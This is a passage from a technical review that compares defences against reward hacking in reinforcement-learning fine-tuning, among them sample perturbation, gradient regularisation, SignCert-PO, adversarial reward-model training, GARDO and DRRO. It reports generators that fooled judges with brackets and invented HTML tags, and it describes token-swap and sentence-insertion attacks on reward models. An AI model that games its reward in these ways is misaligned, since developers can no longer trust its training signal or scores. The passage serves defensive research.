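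The closest published experiment is by Ono and colleagues, who trained language models with policy gradients but perturbed the reward model's final weights, w, instead of the reply. If h̄ is the average of h over the group, changing w by at most ε can reduce the size of a reply's advantage by

ε‖h − h̄‖

Unlike ρ‖w‖, this reduction differs between replies, so it can change which ones training favours. It also avoids the problem of distance between texts, because every reply stays as written. If the reduction is larger than the original advantage, the advantage changes sign and training moves the reply's probability in the opposite direction.

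Ono and colleagues used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. On a summarisation task, a model with 1 billion parameters beat human-written summaries 60.0% of the time with their method and 21.0% with ordinary training. A different model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better with their method (66.0%) than with ordinary training (66.9%). They also used the stand-in to choose the settings for every method, so the results may be better than a developer without such a stand-in could expect.

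In one of their checks, replies' advantages that were harder to flip by changing w also tended to keep their sign under random noise in the input embeddings, with a rank correlation of 0.67. However, random noise is a milder test than a worst-case perturbation.

### Rewards that return only a number

A human rater, a rule-based check or a commercial model behind an interface may return only a score. A developer then has to estimate the worst case by scoring altered copies of the sample.

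Random moves are very inefficient for images. In d dimensions, a random direction typically has only 1/√d of its length along the gradient. A 1024 by 1024 colour image has 3,145,728 values, so a random move of length ρ typically changes the score by about 1/1,770 of the first-order drop ρ‖g‖, and half of these moves raise the score.

Keeping the lowest of many scores helps very slowly. It is better to use all the scores, by measuring the slope along K random directions at right angles to each other and combining the results into one step. That step typically captures √(K/d) of the first-order drop:

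| Altered copies scored | Share of drop, keeping the lowest score | Share of drop, combining all the slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14% | 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 0.22% | 5.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.27% | 56% |

Reaching 10% would take about 31,500 copies of each image with the combined method. Keeping the lowest score instead would take a number of copies more than 6,800 digits long. Both calculations assume exact scores, but a judge that gives whole-number marks would usually show no change.

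Searching fewer dimensions would help, because at HPSv2's input size of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, a random direction captures only about 1/388 of the drop that the gradient direction gives. One could also train a differentiable model to imitate the black-box reward, use its gradient to choose δ, and score x + δ with the real reward. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* uses gradients from an imitation model this way. The method works only to the extent that the two models' gradients agree.

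Perturbing the prompt is easier, because the generator is differentiable even if the reward isn't. Tang and colleagues estimate the gradient for their prompt perturbations from the rewards of sampled answers. To perturb the answers, a developer could score several paraphrases of each one and keep the lowest score, which would at least restrict the search to readable text.

Kim and Sim mention an alternative, the average reward under Gaussian noise, which can also be estimated by sampling, without a gradient. But noise of length ρ changes the average reward by only about ½ρ² times the average curvature over all 3.1 million directions. If r curves sharply in only a few of them, the average reward will barely change.

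## How does it compare with other defences against reward-model error?

Besides perturbing the sample, developers can perturb the parameters of the generator or the reward model, retrain the reward model, or limit how much the generator changes. These defences address different errors. Researchers tested them on different tasks with different judges, so comparing scores across experiments doesn't show which method is better.

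### Averaging over random changes to the sample

Kim and Sim were partly inspired by randomised smoothing, a defence for classifiers. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and returns the class the classifier picks most often. If one class wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the input within a certain radius can alter the result. The classifier needs no retraining.

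The equivalent for a reward model is the average score over noisy copies of a sample, E[r(x + ξ)], where each number in ξ has standard deviation σ. In one dimension, this average catches the same errors as the worst-case reward. With uniform noise of up to a on either side, the false spike in the three-bump example averages 1.5 − 15a at its peak and the correct hill averages 1 − 0.25a. The correct hill therefore scores higher than the spike once a exceeds about 0.034, which is twice the radius required with the worst-case search. The false broad hill scores higher than the correct hill at every noise level.

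On images, random noise must be much stronger than a worst-case step to have the same effect. Suppose a score depends on one faint pattern spread evenly over all 786,432 numbers of an image, and the extra reward disappears once the image moves 0.05 along that pattern. A worst-case step can move it that far by changing each number by about 0.00006. Random noise typically does so only if σ is also 0.05, which adds visible grain of about 13 levels in an 8-bit file. The reward model may score such a grainy image badly for reasons unrelated to the pattern.

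Smoothing also limits how steep the average score can be. If r lies between −1 and 1, the slope of the average can't exceed 0.8/σ, however jagged r is. With faint noise of σ = 0.01, the limit is 80, which is too high to be useful because even a slope of 1 would be very steep for HPSv2.

Smoothing has the advantage of needing little compute. The gradient at a single noisy copy equals the smoothed gradient on average, so training could use one fresh copy per update and avoid the extra reward-model passes that RSA-FT needs.

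Random crops, shifts and resizing may work better than noise. Moving a picture by one pixel changes many pixel values but hardly changes what a viewer sees, so it can break a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions. The developer has to choose changes that don't affect the true reward. Mirroring, for example, would spoil any text in the picture.

### Perturbing the generator's parameters

Ackermann and colleagues use gradient regularisation, which subtracts a multiple of ‖∇θ E[r]‖² from the expected reward to steer training away from parameters where the reward changes steeply. Like RSA-FT, it uses a second gradient at slightly shifted parameters. It reuses the replies that the language model has already written, whereas RSA-FT has to generate a second image because its gradient passes through the image. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on maths problems, writing the replies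 took 7.4 seconds per update, and regularisation lengthened the rest of the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, which added about 1% to the total time.

They tested the method on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On AlpacaFarm, the model GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and later judged the replies against reference answers. On GSM8K, a small language model saw the correct answer and gave each solution a score from 1 to 5 as the reward. The figures below are win rates for AlpacaFarm and accuracy for GSM8K:

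| Training | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No defence | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

(0.5B means 0.5 billion parameters.)

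Without a defence, the 1.5B model finished far below its starting accuracy on GSM8K. Ackermann and colleagues saw undefended models fill their solutions with brackets and invented HTML tags, which fooled the judge. In a run with the 0.5B model, the gradient norm rose as the reward hacking began, as their theory predicts.

More evidence for the theory came from a variant of the KL penalty that periodically resets its reference to the current model. Within each cycle, the gradient norm eventually fell, and so did the reward model's error on the current replies. On a summarisation task, these resets raised one model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Simply weakening an ordinary KL penalty didn't produce as high a win rate.

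Some of the benefit of gradient regularisation may be unrelated to reward-model error. It still raised the 0.5B model's accuracy from 52.1% to 56.2% when a rule checked the maths answers. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this gain to less focus on an easy bonus for correct formatting, but better optimisation could also explain it.

This defence works with rewards that have no gradient, such as the GSM8K judge, where one-step sample perturbation is impossible. Both methods can lead the generator to flat but incorrect maxima, a weakness that this defence's inventors acknowledge. For images, the only comparable evidence here is the RSA-FT ablation, where perturbing the parameters alone raised ten of the twelve scores.

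### Perturbing the reward model's parameters

The further a reply's features h lie from the group average h̄, the more a small change to the reward model's final weights w can alter its advantage A. Ono and colleagues use this to find the length of the smallest change to w that could bring the advantage to zero, beyond which training would push the reply the other way:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The SignCert-PO method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where Δ is the certified sign-preservation radius and ε is the size of the error to allow for.

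Suppose one reply has an advantage of 0.5 and is at distance 1 from the group's average features, while another has an advantage of 0.8 and is at distance 4. Their radii are 0.5 and 0.2. With ε = 0.3, the first advantage falls to 0.2 and the second to −0.4. Training then makes the second reply less likely, even though it had the higher score.

SignCert-PO sets ε so that a chosen share of the replies in each batch have radii below ε. In one group of runs this share was 40%, so the method reversed 40% of the advantages. It uses a separate worst-case w for each reply. Ono and colleagues proved that a single worst-case w for all replies would add the same correction to the update whether or not a particular reply's score was reliable.

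On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training lowered the win rate of a 1.5B model from 37.8% to 26.9% and that of a 3B model from 47.9% to 42.3%. Training with SignCert-PO raised the win rates of the same starting models to 48.6% and 50.8%. SignCert-PO beat ordinary training and three other defences in five of six combinations of model and task.

SignCert-PO adds negligible computation, because the reward model already calculates h when it scores a reply. But it didn't remove the need for a KL penalty, since training with a very weak penalty collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO.

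The method can catch an overrated reply that doesn't resemble any steep peak, as long as its features are unusual and its lead over the group is small. If every reply in the group shares a fault, subtracting h̄ removes the fault from the calculation.

In *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) address parameter sensitivity while training the scoring model. They study offline design, where an engineer has records of past experiments but can't run new ones. The engineer fits a surrogate model g(x; ω) to the records and searches for the design with the highest prediction, so the search can exploit errors in g just as a generator exploits errors in r.

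Dao and colleagues' method, IGNITE, limits how far the surrogate's average prediction can change when its parameters move by up to ρ. To first order, the largest such change is ρ times the norm of the gradient of the average prediction. The idea is that if the true function lies within ρ of the surrogate in parameter space, and predictions barely change in that region, then the surrogate must be close to the truth. They report improvements of up to 9.6% when they add IGNITE to existing design methods.

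The argument depends on the true function being that close, which nobody can check from the records alone. The average can also stay the same while individual predictions change a lot, for example if shifting the parameters raises half of them by 1 and lowers the other half by 1. IGNITE requires two extra gradients per training step, and it can't help a developer who has only a finished reward model.

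### Retraining the reward model on adversarial examples

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for a reward model's errors and then train a new model to avoid them. Each round of their method, Adv-RM, has four steps:

1. Train a language model to write replies that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores low.
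2. Keep the replies on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary reply that the target scores above average, and label the ordinary reply as the winner.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.

The attack worked on large public reward models. Human judges agreed that a 27B Skywork model had scored the worse reply higher in every case, and that Nemotron models with 70 and 340 billion parameters had done so in 83% and 79% of cases. The Skywork model overrated replies that repeated the prompt, the 70B Nemotron model overrated long replies with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model overrated text without punctuation. An attack that only swapped words for synonyms succeeded in 13% to 20% of cases, so small edits to ordinary replies rarely exposed these errors.

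Retraining the reward model with Adv-RM mainly made later training more stable. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a separate test with a stand-in for the true reward, performance peaked only slightly higher but declined much less afterwards. Two rounds of Adv-RM raised the total computation from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adv-RM can also miss errors that both reward models share, and adding too many adversarial pairs made the results worse.

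Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared several kinds of adversarial training. One perturbs the token embeddings with a single gradient step, much as RSA-FT perturbs an image, but updates the reward model's parameters. They then tested each reward model with two attacks. The first made up to 512 token swaps in a rejected reply until it outscored the chosen one. The second inserted an unrelated sentence into a chosen reply and succeeded if the score rose.

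| Training of the reward model | Token-swap attack succeeded | Inserted sentence raised the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 2.33% |
| One-step embedding perturbations | 92.7% | 1.99% |
| Token swaps | 68.3% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 92.0% | 0.03% |
| Combined methods | 64.7% | 0.03% |

Training against one attack protected mainly against that attack, and the embedding perturbations helped least. Swaps proposed by another language model still succeeded against the combined model 97% of the time, although they needed 83 edits on average instead of 49.

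Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the ordinary and the combined reward models. A language-model judge preferred the generator trained with the combined model in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary model in 42.6%, with the rest tied. With a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. These differences are statistically significant but small. The generators trained with the combined model also drifted less from the original.

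### Why a frozen model doesn't become a robust one

RSA-FT takes the gradient ∇r(x + δ) from the original network, at a slightly different image, so the network learns no new features as it would in adversarial training. Kim and Sim's comparison with robust classifiers can give the impression that RSA-FT gets the benefits of that training anyway. They cite research on using classifiers to guide image generators, where ordinary classifiers made the images worse and adversarially trained ones, which had learned new features, reduced the problem.

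Suppose a reward is r = a + 0.5p, where a measures something people like and p measures a meaningless pattern. The gradient is (1, 0.5) everywhere, so the worst-case reward is r − 1.12ρ. Every image loses the same amount, so training continues to add the pattern as strongly as before. If a developer retrained the reward model on pairs that differed only in the pattern, with the clean image always winning, the coefficient 0.5 would fall. This correction would apply to new images containing the pattern, whether or not nearby images scored lower.

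Retraining can also enable the reward model to detect faults it previously missed, such as a sixth finger, provided the labels are right and the network is capable enough. RSA-FT can't do that, but it avoids the work of retraining and the risk of introducing new errors.

### Staying close to the original generator

A KL penalty subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the generator's distribution has moved from that of the original. If training could reach the exact optimum, the final probability of a sample x would be

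p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where p₀ is its original probability. Suppose two images start out equally likely and r overrates one of them by 0.1. With β = 0.04, the overrated image ends up 12 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.01, it ends up about 22,000 times as likely. The penalty doesn't depend on how steep r is, so it can hold back a broad error that the original generator rarely produced. It does little about faults that were already common, and it holds back real improvements along with errors.

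*GARDO* applies the penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. It calculates each image's uncertainty as the share of the batch that the image outscores on the training reward, minus the average share it outscores on two other reward models. An image that outscores 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 40% on the others has an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. The method penalises roughly the most uncertain 10% of images. It also resets the reference generator periodically and gives more weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

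The experiments trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning. These results come from 2,000 steps with GenEval, the test of whether requested objects appear, as the training reward:

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 |

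GARDO matched the training reward of the run without a penalty and lost much less quality. The run with the ordinary KL penalty had the best PickScore and HPSv3, but it had made less progress on GenEval. A comparison at equal GenEval scores would show whether GARDO reduces hacking more than the KL penalty does.

The two other reward models, ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer, add little computation for still images, but *GARDO* acknowledges that relying on them could be a problem for video. Their scores also have to differ from the training reward's where that reward is wrong. If all three models overrate the same images, the uncertainty stays low and the penalty doesn't apply.

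### Hedging against a wrong reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the replies fixed and let their rewards vary. For one prompt, the reward model gives the replies a list of scores r̂, and an adversary may change the scores by at most δ in total. The usual robust method maximises the lowest expected reward that the adversary can cause. Their method, DRRO, minimises the largest regret, which is the gap between the generator's expected reward and the best expected reward possible under the same altered scores.

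Suppose the reward model scores two replies 1 and 0.8, and δ is 0.5. Ordinary training puts all the probability on the first. The usual robust method splits the probability evenly, because the adversary does most damage to whichever reply is more likely. DRRO splits it 70 to 30, which gives some protection against reward-model error while still favouring the higher-scoring reply. As δ grows, DRRO also approaches an even split.

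A language model has too many possible replies to list, so in practice DRRO adds a bonus to the sampled ones. The bonus is largest for replies with a high score and a low probability. The budget δ increases as the generator drifts from the original, but DRRO puts no KL penalty on the drift.

Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5B model on conversation prompts and measured its improvement with a separate reward model. DRRO peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO (the ordinary policy-gradient method) and 0.79 for the usual robust method, averaged over five runs. A simpler version of DRRO reached only 1.17, so the result depends on how the bonus is estimated. The researchers also used the separate reward model to help choose the settings and to find each method's peak, so a developer without one would need another way to decide when to stop.

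The poor result for the usual robust method is a reason for caution about pessimism in general, since RSA-FT also maximises a worst case. But it doesn't test RSA-FT, which limits the adversary to rewards that r gives to nearby samples. Wang and colleagues also proved that DRRO gets at least as much true reward as the usual method when the reward model ranks every reply correctly. The theorem doesn't cover the replies that matter most in reward hacking, which the reward model ranks too high.

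### Which defences can catch broad, flat errors?

Take the earlier example of a reward model that gives a bonus to photorealistic pictures. These defences could catch the error under different conditions:

| Defence | When it could reduce the bonus |
|---|---|
| Worst-case or random changes to the sample | The bonus falls sharply close to the image |
| Changes to the generator's parameters | A small parameter change alters the bonus sharply |
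| Changes to the reward model's weights | Photorealistic images are unusual in their group and only narrowly ahead |
| Adversarial retraining | The search finds such images and a second reward model scores them low |
| KL penalty | The original generator rarely made such images for that prompt |
| GARDO | The other reward models don't share the bonus |
| DRRO | The budget is large enough to spread probability to other styles |

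The first two conditions probably fail for a bonus that increases gradually with realism. Adversarial retraining, KL penalties and GARDO have a better chance against such a bonus because they use information from outside r, either from another reward model or from the original generator. DRRO uses no such information, so it hedges against an error without identifying it.

### Combining defences

A retrained reward model can replace r in any of these methods, including RSA-FT. Perturbing the sample would then target steep errors that survived the retraining. Tamber and colleagues kept a KL penalty when they trained against their retrained models, and Ono and colleagues found that SignCert-PO still needed one. A KL penalty would also suit RSA-FT, because it can limit drift into images that r overrates smoothly.

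SignCert-PO, GARDO and DRRO all change the advantages or penalties in a policy gradient, so they can't be used in direct reward fine-tuning without modification. A developer could combine them with sample perturbation by using the worst-case reward as the score in a policy-gradient method. SignCert-PO would then also have to take its features from the perturbed sample, so that the features match the score.

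Some defences may work against each other when combined. While an overrated image is still rare, GARDO is meant to keep it from becoming more likely if the other reward models score it low, but DRRO gives it a bonus for its high score and low probability. Other defences may overlap, as the two RSA-FT perturbations seemed to do for ReFL and AlignProp, so a third penalty on steepness might add computation with little benefit.
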